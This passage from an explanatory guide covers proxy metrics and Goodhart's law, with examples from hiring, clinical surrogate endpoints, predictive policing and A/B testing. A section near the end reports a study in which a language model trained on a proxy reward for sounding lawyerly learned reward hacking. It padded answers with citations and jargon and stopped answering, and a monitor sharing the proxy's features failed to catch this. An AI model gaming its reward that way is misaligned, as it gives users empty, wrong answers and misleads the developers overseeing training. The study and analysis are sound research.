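- *Discriminant validity* means that the measurement does not capture some other concept. Tests of social intelligence have struggled here because their scores correlate highly with mental alertness. Sick days may partly measure who has small children.
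- *Predictive validity* means that the measurement predicts other things that should follow from the concept. If sick days measured productivity, people who took few of them this year should produce more next year.

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of predictive validity in child welfare. A model that predicted whether a child would be removed from home also identified children at higher risk of later going to hospital with an injury. Its developers took this as evidence that removal was a reasonable proxy for harm. A failed test is harder to interpret, because people may have defined the concept badly, measured it badly, or both (*Position*, 2025).

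A measurement can also have *face validity*, which means it looks plausible. Sick days have it, which is probably why employers use them, but face validity is weak evidence that a measure is right. Coston and colleagues say that a measure without face validity can be rejected, but one with it may still be wrong.

### Step 1: State the objective without naming the metric

The chain's managers should write down what they want without using the words absence, attendance or reliability. Coston and colleagues suggest imagining an oracle who can answer any question about the future, and deciding what to ask. Managers would be more likely to ask how much useful work an applicant would do in a year than how many days the applicant would be ill. They can then list how the sick-day record might differ from the oracle's answer, and for which people.

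"Useful work" needs a more specific definition. For a cashier, it might mean serving customers quickly and correctly and being kind to those who need help. For a night-shift worker, it might mean full shelves by six in the morning. The managers may need a different objective for each job, although they use the sick-day count as the metric for all of them.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the "Oracle Test", in which people imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and then ask what would still worry them. For example, an employer that could predict sick days perfectly still wouldn't know how fast anyone works or who comes in with flu.

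### Step 2: Draw what causes the metric

Next, the managers write "sick days" in the middle of a page and draw an arrow to it from everything that affects the count. The causes include a person's health, the physical demands of the job, small children at home, sick pay, the number of scheduled shifts and how the store manager records absences. They then add "useful work" and its causes, and mark every cause of sick days that is not part of the objective.

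Health has arrows to both sick days and the amount of work people do, and attendance also affects how much they do. But skill and speed, which probably explain much of the difference between two cashiers, have no direct arrow to sick days. The managers would have to mark almost every cause on the page.

The drawing should also include the company's own past decisions, because these affect the records. Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of what they call *target variable bias*, or ways a label can differ from the outcome decision-makers care about.

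| Source | What happens | Example with sick days |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the objective | The record shows absence, not work done |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | The chain gave people with bad backs lighter work, so they took fewer sick days |
| Selective labels | The outcome is known only for some people | The chain has no record for applicants it rejected |
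| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured some kinds of people | The chain rarely hired people with gaps in employment, so the model has few examples of them |
| Confounding | Something unrecorded affected both the decision and the outcome | Interviewers hired people with gaps only if they looked healthy |

Measurement error can affect any label. The other four arise when the decision affects the outcome, as treatment did in the records of pneumonia patients. They don't arise when a model estimates the calories in a meal, since the estimate does not change the food.

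The right prediction also depends on what the company is deciding. It needs to predict how each applicant would perform if hired when it is choosing whom to hire, and how many days of work each employee would miss without physiotherapy when it is choosing whom to offer it to.

Guerdan and colleagues distinguish *measurement*, choosing a recorded variable to represent the objective, from *prediction*, training a model to forecast that variable. Testing the model on held-out records evaluates only the prediction.

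### Step 3: Name the cheapest way to move the metric

The third step is to find the easiest way for each person involved to improve the number. Several ways are easier than making the staff healthier. A cashier can come in ill or use a day of holiday. A store manager can leave an absence unrecorded. Head office can cut sick pay or reject applicants who seem likely to fall ill.

The managers then ask whether anyone would welcome each change. Working through a mild cold might increase output, but the chain gains nothing when an absence goes unrecorded, and it may lose a good cashier if it rejects an applicant because of an old illness. By comparison, a cashier who wants to serve more customers per hour can do it mainly by working faster, which her employer would like. She might also become curt with people who need help packing, which is easy but unwelcome, though it is not the main way to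 raise that metric.

Staff usually know these methods before managers do. The chain could ask ten cashiers, without recording their names, how they would halve their sick days by next month. A model or a determined employee may still find a method that nobody mentioned, which only a trial with live data could reveal.

### Step 4: Compare the metric with a reference measure

A *reference measure* is a slower or more expensive measurement of the objective that a team applies to a sample. For cashiers, the chain could combine till records with notes from a trained observer who watches several shifts. It should not rely on supervisors' ratings if supervisors already think badly of people who are often absent. Coston and colleagues repeat a warning that a second measure may share the first's limitations, in which case the two can agree and both be wrong.

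A single correlation across all staff can miss the problem, because the average relationship may not hold for every group or at the extremes where the chain makes its decisions. The table gives invented results for annual output, on which the average employee scores about 100.

| Sick days in the year | Staff without young children | Staff with young children |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 100 | 102 |
| 3–9 | 99 | 101 |
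| 10 or more | 91 | 99 |

The chain could hardly use sick days to pick its best workers for a prize, as the first two rows show. Only the bottom row matters for finding its least productive workers. In that row, parents produce 8 points more than other staff with similar absence, perhaps because they took some of their sick days when a child was ill. The same number of sick days means different things for the two groups, as the same risk score did for Black and White patients.

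The sample has to include enough people from the bottom row. If 6% of staff take ten or more sick days, a random sample of 200 will include about 12 of them, of whom perhaps 4 have young children. If output has a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap between the average for those 4 and the average for the other 8 has a standard error of about 9 points, which is larger than the 8-point gap. With 60 people in each group, the standard error falls to 2.7 points. The chain should therefore sample most heavily among the people its decisions will affect.

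Proxies can also fail for the models that developers most want to compare. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that methods for estimating an AI model's benchmark score from a small subset of the questions fail for the best-performing models.

### Step 5: Train on another plausible label

The chain can train a second model with the same inputs but a different label, such as the output of current cashiers, and compare the two models' rankings. Guerdan and colleagues describe a related method, *outcome cross-validation*, in which a team trains a model on one proxy and tests how well it predicts several others. Good results across all of them suggest that the first proxy is suitable. But average performance can hide a large change in who gets chosen, as it did in the health-care experiment.

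Suppose the chain's two models each pick the best 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 names are on both lists. The managers should look at the 40 applicants who are only on the first list and the 40 who are only on the second. If 3 of the 40 chosen only by the sick-day model have an employment gap, compared with 15 of the 40 chosen only by the output model, then using sick days instead of output puts applicants with such gaps at a disadvantage.

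This comparison doesn't show which label is better, so the chain still needs the reference measure. If the two lists had been almost the same, the choice of label would have mattered little, but both labels could still have had the same fault.

### A statistical test for predicting the wrong thing

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns discriminant validity into a formal test. If a model meant to predict success at law school predicts applicants' race just as well, there is reason to doubt what it has learned. Similarly, an effect in the placebo group of a drug trial casts doubt on the drug. The test covers models that predict yes-or-no outcomes and does not require observing the true objective.

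The chain could use it on the "reliability score" it has trained on sick days:

1. *Choose the outcomes.* A permissible outcome is a reasonable stand-in for the objective, such as above-median output. An impermissible outcome is one that the score should not be predicting. It can be a characteristic such as race, or simply a different result, such as taking fewer sick days than the median employee.
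2. *Calibrate the score to each outcome.* On records set aside for this purpose, the analyst fits a curve that converts the score into a probability, with a separate curve for each outcome. A score of 7 might mean a 60% chance of above-median output and an 80% chance of few sick days.
3. *Compare losses case by case.* The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so a confident wrong prediction costs the most. If a cashier with a score of 7 had high output and few sick days, her losses are 0.51 for output and 0.22 for sick days. For her, the score predicted sick days better.
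4. *Test the difference across everyone.* The analyst starts from the assumption that the score predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible one, and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject it.

If there is one permissible outcome, the final step uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for both the direction and the relative size of each person's difference. If there are several, the analyst ranks the outcomes for each person from best to worst predicted and averages the impermissible outcome's rank across people. She then shuffles each person's losses many times to see how often chance alone gives an average at least that high.

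The chain's score would almost certainly fail, since it was built to predict sick days.

### The law-school result

Coston tried the test on a model that predicted whether law-school applicants would earn above-median first-year grades, using their admission-test scores and undergraduate grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The impermissible ones were gender and race, with race recorded only as White or non-White.

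The model passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of applicants and the best predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race, which was the best predicted for 91%. A second version, trained to make race hard to infer, also failed. Its scores had a correlation of 0.10 with race, lower than with any of the permissible outcomes, so checking correlations alone would have suggested that it was valid.

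The race result is weaker evidence than the 91% suggests, because 93% of the applicants in the data were White. Even a score that contained no information about the applicants would fail the test. After calibration, it would give every applicant a 93% chance of being White and a 50% chance of having above-median grades. The loss for race would be 0.07 for each White applicant, while the loss for grades would be 0.69 for everyone, so the score would appear to predict race better than grades for 93% of applicants.

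Coston intends the calibration step to keep differences in how common the outcomes are from distorting the comparison, but the step does not appear to succeed. The result for family income also suggests this. About 8% of applicants had a high income, and the model's AUROC for income was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Yet its loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases, and the model did not pass.

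The first model's AUROC is better evidence that its scores track race. It was 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for first-year grades, and AUROC does not depend on how common each outcome is. For gender it was 0.50, the same as guessing, which supports the pass for gender. The problem does not arise in the supermarket example because both outcomes split the staff in half. An analyst who cannot arrange an even split could compare each loss with the loss of a forecast that gives everyone the average rate.

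### What a pass or a failure means

A failed test is inconclusive. The score may be predicting the wrong thing, but the sample may also be too small to show the difference, or one outcome may be much rarer than the other. Coston recommends collecting more data first. If the model still fails, the team should reconsider the label and whether the task is suitable for prediction. The team should not keep adjusting the model until it passes, because with enough attempts a version may pass by luck.

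Passing a test rules out only the alternative that the analyst tested. The law-school model's pass for gender does not show whether it would pass for disability or age. If a test showed that the chain's score was not predicting whether someone has young children, the score could still be predicting chronic illness.

Coston's second example shows further limits. It tests COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Using records from Broward County, Florida, Coston took re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome, and being under 25 and being Black as the impermissible ones. The score failed for age. It also narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025, which had been halved from 0.05 because there were two tests. The score would have passed if race had been the only test.

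Even if COMPAS had clearly passed the test, that would not have shown that it predicts crime. Arrests also depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. The test compares how well the score predicts two recorded outcomes, so it can't show whether the permissible outcome measures crime well. The data also covered only defendants who had been released, while courts use the score to make decisions about all defendants.

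### If there is no single objective

Managers often have not decided what they want, although the procedure assumes that they have and only need to write it down. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) defines value capture as what happens when people with rich or unformed values meet a simplified version of them and let that version dominate their decisions. The paper describes a couple who skipped operas and dinners on a holiday with friends because they had not yet walked enough steps.

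People can adopt a metric in place of values they already held, or before they have worked out what they want. Nguyen cites research on American law-school rankings. Before the rankings existed, choosing a school often led students to think about whether they wanted to do research, corporate law or activism. Afterwards, most seemed simply to want the highest-ranked school that would take them. A student who had not yet decided what they wanted had no earlier objective to compare with the ranking.

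Step 4 is open to a serious objection, because someone has to decide what the reference measure should measure, and people may disagree. Suppose the owner of a store chain wants high sales per hour of wages, a store manager wants short queues, and the staff want the work shared fairly. They may disagree about whether a cashier who chats with lonely customers is productive. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes about how to measure a concept from disputes about what it should mean, which are about values. They argue that people should debate these values openly instead of hiding them in the mathematics, where those affected are less able to take part.

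The procedure can still help here, because writing the objective down shows that the three disagree. The chain can then use a separate reference measure for each view. If sick days match all three measures poorly, the chain can reject sick days as a metric without settling the disagreement. If they match only one well, the managers will know whose priorities the metric serves. The second and third steps need even less agreement, since people with different aims can still see that an unrecorded absence helps none of them.

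Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a more formal reason to think that people can reject a bad metric without agreeing on a complete objective. The paper does not deny that a true objective exists. Its model starts by assuming one, then shows how little of that assumption the argument needs. In one example, the true value of a situation is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and limited resources require that

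2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

If happiness and beauty both start at 3, the total is 6. Someone who can measure only happiness, and maximises it, ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls to about 4.25. If both had started at 2, the same push would have raised the total slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. So the harm from maximising a partial metric depends partly on how good things were beforehand.

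Neth's main condition is that the metric leaves out something so important that any possible situation with the least of it would be worse than the present one. If this holds, maximizing the metric must eventually make things worse than they are now. The condition requires only that people can judge some situations better than others. They may leave some pairs unranked, and they don't need to assign a number to how good each situation is.

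The owner, manager and staff could probably all agree that the store would be worse than it is now if everyone with flu came to work. That would be reason enough not to reward low sick-day counts without limit. However, the result applies only to the end point of maximisation, so it can't be used to predict how soon the harm begins. All good things also compete for resources in the model, but healthy staff are more likely to come to work, so a real chain would have some reason to protect their health.

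Nguyen also describes a form of value capture that step 1 could easily miss. In *application capture*, people still describe their values in rich terms but judge particular cases by the metric. A manager may sincerely write that she wants helpful, capable staff, then promote whoever has taken the fewest sick days. To detect this, the chain could read the reasons she gave for her last twenty promotions. Nguyen does not object to using a metric as a rule of thumb if people regularly check whether it still serves their fuller values, and change or drop it when it does not.

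## Checking that the metric still tracks the objective once it is optimised

A metric can pass every test on existing records and still fail in use. The records show how the metric and the objective moved while nobody was trying to raise the metric, but a company needs to know what happens to the objective when it acts to raise the metric. Medical researchers face the same problem. Trials that measure survival can take years, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, which is an early outcome, such as blood pressure or tumour size, used to predict a treatment's effect on a later outcome that matters.

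### Heart drugs that improved the metric

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were unusually likely to die suddenly. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports an almost fourfold increase in their risk of cardiac death. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed the irregular beats, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had tested whether suppressing the beats kept people alive. According to NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), many doctors thought a trial would be unethical because they believed the drugs obviously worked.

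The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial went ahead anyway. Its researchers first gave patients the drugs and checked their heart recordings. The *Preliminary report* (1989) says that the drugs suppressed the irregular beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, or 75%, and only those patients entered the randomised comparison. Everyone who received a drug in the comparison had therefore already responded well by the surrogate measure. After an average of 10 months, the deaths in the encainide and flecainide part of the trial were as follows:

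| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, and later results showed that moricizine also increased the risk of death. The trial did not establish how the drugs killed people. It also covered a narrow group of patients, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended its result to people with other heart conditions.

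Fleming and DeMets describe four ways a surrogate can fail. It may correlate with the disease without being part of what causes the harm. The disease may cause harm in several ways, only one of which involves the surrogate, and a treatment may affect that one alone. A treatment may also work without changing the surrogate, so that a useful drug appears to have no effect. The treatment may also have effects unrelated to the disease. They consider this last failure the most important, and no study of untreated patients could reveal it.

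The same surrogate can be reliable for one treatment and misleading for another. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol treatments, including diets, hormones and several drugs. On average, the treatments lowered cholesterol by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but raised deaths from other causes by 24%, so total mortality rose by 1%. In a Scandinavian trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. Someone who saw only the cholesterol readings would have expected simvastatin to work better, but would not have known that the other treatments, on average, did not reduce total mortality.

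### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict condition for calling something a surrogate: a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, the central requirement is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

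To be valid, a surrogate must predict the outcome, and the treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Once a patient's surrogate value is known, knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve the prediction of the outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes that a surrogate may meet these conditions for one treatment and fail them for another.

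When the central requirement fails, an action can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome, even though the two are positively correlated. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, and *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the heart drugs as an example.

A simple example illustrates the paradox. Suppose a music service finds that subscribers who "like" songs are more likely to renew, so it tests a flashing like button on 1,000 users and keeps the old button for another 1,000. The flashing button persuades 200 more people to like songs but doesn't make them enjoy the music more. It also irritates everyone who sees it, which lowers each person's chance of renewing by 3 percentage points.

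| | Old button | Flashing button |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like songs | 300 | 500 |
| Of these, users who renew | 240 (80%) | 325 (65%) |
| Users who don't like songs | 700 | 500 |
| Of these, users who renew | 350 (50%) | 235 (47%) |
| All users who renew | 590 (59%) | 560 (56%) |

The company would have forecast 650 renewals from the old correlation (80% of 500 plus 50% of 500). It gets 560, fewer than with the old button. People who like songs still renew more often than people who don't, so checking the correlation would not reveal the drop in renewals. Prentice's requirement fails because a user who likes songs has an 80% chance of renewing with the old button and a 65% chance with the new one.

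Checking the requirement takes an experiment that measures both likes and renewals, and that experiment already shows the company whether the button was a good idea. The check is useful for the next change only if the relationship between likes and renewals stays the same. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that meeting Prentice's conditions does not prove that the effect on the surrogate causes the effect on the final outcome, because something else may influence both. A 2024 guide to trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls the conditions conceptually important but of limited practical use.

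Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, ask how much the relationship between the surrogate and the true outcome would have to change before a new treatment did harm. They take a completed study that measured both outcomes and a new one that measured only the surrogate, then vary the relationship in controlled ways to estimate how the new treatment might affect the unmeasured outcome. As a simplified example, suppose the completed study implies that a new button will raise renewals by 2 points, and the analyst assumes that the true effect is normally distributed around that estimate with a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance of harm is then about 16%. With a standard deviation of 4 points, it is 31%. The analyst can't tell from the new study which standard deviation is right, so has to judge how much the two treatments differ.

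### Learning from many past experiments

Technology companies run far more experiments than hospitals do, which gives them another way to test a surrogate. At Spotify the long-term goal is often retention, or keeping users on the service, and liking a song is a plausible early sign of it. Schultzberg's *When Proxy Metrics Break* describes teams at the company that shipped changes that raised a proxy by 20% and later found that the long-term metric had barely moved. It gives no details of these experiments, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

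A company can compare the effects on likes and retention across all its past experiments that measured both. If the changes that raised likes most also raised retention most, likes are a promising surrogate for retention when judging similar changes. This is better evidence than a correlation across users, because each data point is the effect of a change the company made.

However, chance can make the two effects appear related. Both estimates come from the same users, and if the group with the new version happens to contain more keen listeners, it will have more likes and higher retention even if the change does nothing. Write a and b for an experiment's true effects on likes and retention, and u and v for the errors in the two estimates. If the errors are independent of the true effects,

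cov(a + u, b + v) = cov(a, b) + cov(u, v)

Suppose the true effects are unrelated, so cov(a, b) = 0. If each true effect has variance 1, each error has variance 3, and the errors have covariance 2.4, the correlation between the estimates is 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. The company would probably adopt a worthless surrogate. Adding more experiments of the same size would only measure the false 0.6 more precisely.

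One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, each with people on both versions. The analyst estimates the effect on likes in the first half and the effect on retention in the second. Different users produce the two errors, so the errors no longer move together, and the covariance between the estimates reflects only the true effects. To find how much retention changes per unit of likes, the analyst divides this by the covariance between the two halves' estimates for likes:

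slope = cov(likes effect in half 1, retention effect in half 2) / cov(likes effect in half 1, likes effect in half 2)

The cost is that each half has twice the error variance of the full experiment, so the method needs many experiments.

In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni and colleagues (2023) instead remove the noise with a statistical model, then look for the weighted combination of short-term metrics that best tracks the long-term effect. They use experiments from a recommendation system. The best combination depends on the size of the new experiment. The combination for a small experiment should give more weight to metrics that can be measured precisely, even if they are less closely related to the long-term outcome.

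Past experiments are a good guide only if the new change resembles them. Results from a hundred experiments that improved recommendations are little help in predicting the effect of a flashing button. Baker (2017), in *Five criteria for using a surrogate endpoint to predict treatment effect*, sets out conditions for the same problem in medicine, including a similar biological mechanism in the old and new treatments. The past experiments may also be unrepresentative, because companies tend to stop following changes that looked bad in the first week.

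### Arrest records that confirm themselves

Some systems alter the records they learn from. Suppose two districts have the same number of drug offences, and each police patrol makes one arrest wherever it goes. Because of past habits, the police have recorded 60 arrests in the north and 40 in the south. Software now recommends sending 80 of each year's 100 patrols to the district with more recorded arrests.

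| | Arrests on record, north | Arrests on record, south | Northern share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After one year | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| After two years | 220 | 80 | 73% |
| After five years | 460 | 140 | 77% |

Each year the software correctly predicts more arrests in the north, so a test on held-back arrest records would confirm its accuracy. A milder rule that divided patrols in proportion to past arrests would not remove the error either, because the police would make 60 arrests in the north and 40 in the south every year.

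In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated the use of a published predictive-policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers mainly to neighbourhoods that already had many recorded drug crimes, although estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and colleagues (2018) used a simple mathematical model to prove that when the crimes patrols record determine where patrols go next, patrols can concentrate in one area far more than its crime rate justifies.

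In the example, the police could correct the records by dividing arrests by patrols. That gives one arrest per patrol in both the north (80 / 80) and the south (20 / 20). The correction fails if the south gets no patrols, because the police learn nothing about it. They could prevent this by assigning some patrols at random and analysing those separately.

Random patrols take up officers' time, and small samples are uninformative. If 10 patrols a year go out at random, 5 to each district, the police can expect about 5 arrests in each, but chance could easily produce 7 in one and 3 in the other. Random patrols also cannot correct for officers who stop some kinds of people more than others. For that, the police need a source that does not depend on their own decisions, such as a survey of residents. Residents' crime reports depend less on police decisions than arrests do, but in Ensign and colleagues'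 model, adding them to the data weakened the feedback loop without removing it. People who distrust the police may also report fewer crimes.

A social media feed has a similar blind spot, because the company that runs it never learns how a user would have reacted to posts the feed did not show her. Showing her a few randomly chosen posts would provide that information, but she would probably find many of them dull.

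### Holdout groups and repeated measurement

A company can keep measuring a change's effect after launch by leaving some users on the old version. Schultzberg says Spotify often gives a new version to 90% of users after an A/B test and keeps the other 10% as a *holdout group* for several weeks, long enough to measure outcomes such as six-week retention.

Suppose a service with a million users launches the flashing button and holds out 100,000 of them. With a renewal rate near 59%, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.16 points, so a loss of 3 points would be unmistakable. If a service with 10,000 users held out the same share, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and its managers could mistake the same loss for chance.

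People in the holdout miss any improvement, and engineers have to maintain two versions. If the change is harmful, 90% of users have it while the company waits. Retention at six weeks is also a proxy for retention over years, so a change that slowly bores people could pass. On social networks, people in the holdout still read posts written for the new version, as in the Facebook and Instagram experiments.

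A holdout also does not help if the company never records the outcome it wants. A company's accounts record renewals, for example, but not the quality of a chatbot's medical advice. In that case, the company needs a reference measure, such as a doctor's assessment, on a fresh sample of answers every week or month. A single comparison before launch is not enough, because optimisation changes which answers people see.

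Suppose doctors grade 200 answers a week, and the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 74%. The standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so one week's drop could be chance. Comparing four weeks of answers before the change with four weeks after it would halve the standard error and make the fall fairly clear. At ten minutes per answer, the grading takes 33 hours a week. The company could reduce this by grading a smaller sample with a larger share of answers that its proxy scores highly, because optimisation concentrates errors there. The measure will fail if the doctors share the proxy's bias, for instance towards confident writing, or if the company starts training the model to get high grades from them.

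### Guardrail metrics

A *guardrail metric* is one that a company will not allow to get much worse, though it does not try to improve it. Schultzberg describes how Spotify combines success metrics with guardrails when making decisions, so a feature that increases engagement does not ship if it badly slows the app. At Bing, sessions per user could have served as a guardrail against the bug that raised searches and revenue.

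A guardrail is also a proxy metric, chosen because someone anticipated a particular harm. In the heart-drug trial, fainting, angina and repeat heart attacks were about as common with the drugs as with the placebo. Doctors who used those outcomes as guardrails would have seen no warning, even though patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on the placebo.

People can also work around a guardrail. A team that must not increase cancellations can make the cancel button harder to find. Even when teams are honest, small losses can add up. If the rule allows each launch to reduce retention by up to 0.2 points, thirty launches in a year could reduce it by 6 points without breaking the rule.

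Adding guardrails raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change has a 64% chance of setting off at least one (1 − 0.95^20). A team that often sees false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

### Watching the proxy during training

Developers can monitor a language model during training by checking whether answers with a high proxy reward are also good answers. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a proxy reward for sounding like a lawyer. It increased with case citations, legal jargon and length, and did not depend on whether the answer was correct. The researchers also recorded a true reward, which was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer.

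Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%, and the share of responses containing a yes or a no fell from 90% to 11%. The proxy reward rose steadily throughout training, while the true reward stayed near zero.

The correlation between the two rewards also stayed near zero. A team monitoring it would have had good reason to reject the proxy early, but would have seen no clear change when the answers began to disappear. Sahoo and Shenk calculated the correlation afterwards from the training logs, so they did not test whether monitoring it during training would have prevented the damage. Calculating the correlation also requires known correct answers, and a developer who has enough of those could train on them directly.

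A simple accuracy test gave a clearer warning. Accuracy on 84 questions not used in training fell from 50% after 15 training steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45. The whole run had 476 steps, so a team that checked regularly could have stopped within the first tenth of it.

Correlation can also mislead because it doesn't show whether the objective is rising or falling. In the button example, likes and renewals stay correlated while renewals fall. In the benign form of Goodhart's law, the correlation weakens among top scorers even though the objective keeps improving. A team should therefore track the level of the objective as well as its correlation with the proxy.

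Sahoo and Shenk also tested a monitor that failed. It scored how lawyerly a response looked and was meant to expose empty showing off. But the score depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded, so it rose to nearly its maximum for almost every response and could no longer separate good responses from bad. They conclude that a monitor must not share the proxy's features. A check on whether citations looked plausible did no better, since all 12 case names it found in one set of responses passed. Some may have been genuine, but only searching a case database could have shown which.

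The training included a KL penalty, but it did not prevent the collapse. Accuracy had already fallen to 33% when the KL divergence was only about 0.007. A KL limit would have had to be extremely tight to prevent this, and nobody could have chosen it without measuring accuracy.

Adding the true reward to the proxy might work better, but its weight matters. A bare correct answer had a proxy reward of about −1.1, while the average response late in training had about 1.0. If w is the weight on correctness, a short correct answer beats a long response with no answer only when

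−1.1 + w > 1.0

so w must be greater than about 2.1. Sahoo and Shenk also suggest asking for the answer first, because the model's responses had grown to fill the 256-token limit, and the final line may simply have been cut off. They have not tested either change. The experiment used one model and one training run, and a test with a higher limit would show whether the model had learned to avoid answering or had only run out of space.

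### Metrics that are harder to exploit

Monitoring detects a failure after it has begun. Manheim proposes ways to design metrics so that people have less to gain from exploiting them.

| Design | How it discourages gaming | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the metric secret | People cannot aim at a number they don't know | Less trust and less feedback | People work it out, or a manager leaks it |
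| Choose the metric after the work | Evaluators can discard a measure that people gamed | Late feedback, and it may look unfair | Evaluators choose whatever justifies a decision they have already made |
| Randomise the weights | Effort spent on gaming one measure may earn nothing | Rewards depend partly on luck | The weights no longer reflect what matters |
| Use several measures | Raising one by a trick may lower another | More data to collect and explain | One trick raises them all |
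| Reward a fixed standard | Nobody gains by going beyond it | No reason to do better | The standard becomes a target |

Suppose a cashier can earn a €100 bonus by gaming one measure, which takes extra effort she values at €40. If she knows which measure counts, she gains €60. If her employer will draw one of five measures at random, her expected bonus is €20, which is less than the effort is worth to her. A cashier who does all parts of the job well would still earn the full €100, whichever measure is drawn. But if one trick raises all five measures, choosing among them at random doesn't discourage gaming. Manheim gives the example of students who cheat in tests, which adding tests in more subjects would not prevent.

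Schultzberg also recommends using several proxies and argues that when independent ones rise together, the company is probably creating real value. Independence matters because in the legal experiment, citations, jargon and length all rose while accuracy collapsed. The training rewarded all three, and padding could increase them together.

A fixed standard can change behaviour unexpectedly. Manheim describes a rule that limited airline crews' hours on duty. Airlines had to record the hours and then tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, so some crews may have been more tired than before. Sales bonuses with a fixed target can work better, because staff who reach the target have less reason to pressure customers or take credit for a colleague's sale.

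Manheim supports these proposals with reasoning and examples but does not compare them experimentally, so their relative benefits are uncertain. Some, such as secrecy, also suit people better than software, because a training algorithm repeats whatever the reward favours and can exploit it without knowing how it works. Secrecy can protect a final test that developers never use in training, but each time they choose between versions by their scores on that test, they select partly for its errors, so they need new questions from time to time.

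An organisation can also keep a measure without rewarding anyone for it. Manheim suggests that a company use performance figures to find staff who could mentor their colleagues, rather than to set bonuses. This removes much of the reason to manipulate the figures, but a later manager may attach rewards to them again. In Britain, the government introduced a phonics check for six-year-olds to identify children at risk of reading problems, but the check soon became a way to judge their teachers and schools.
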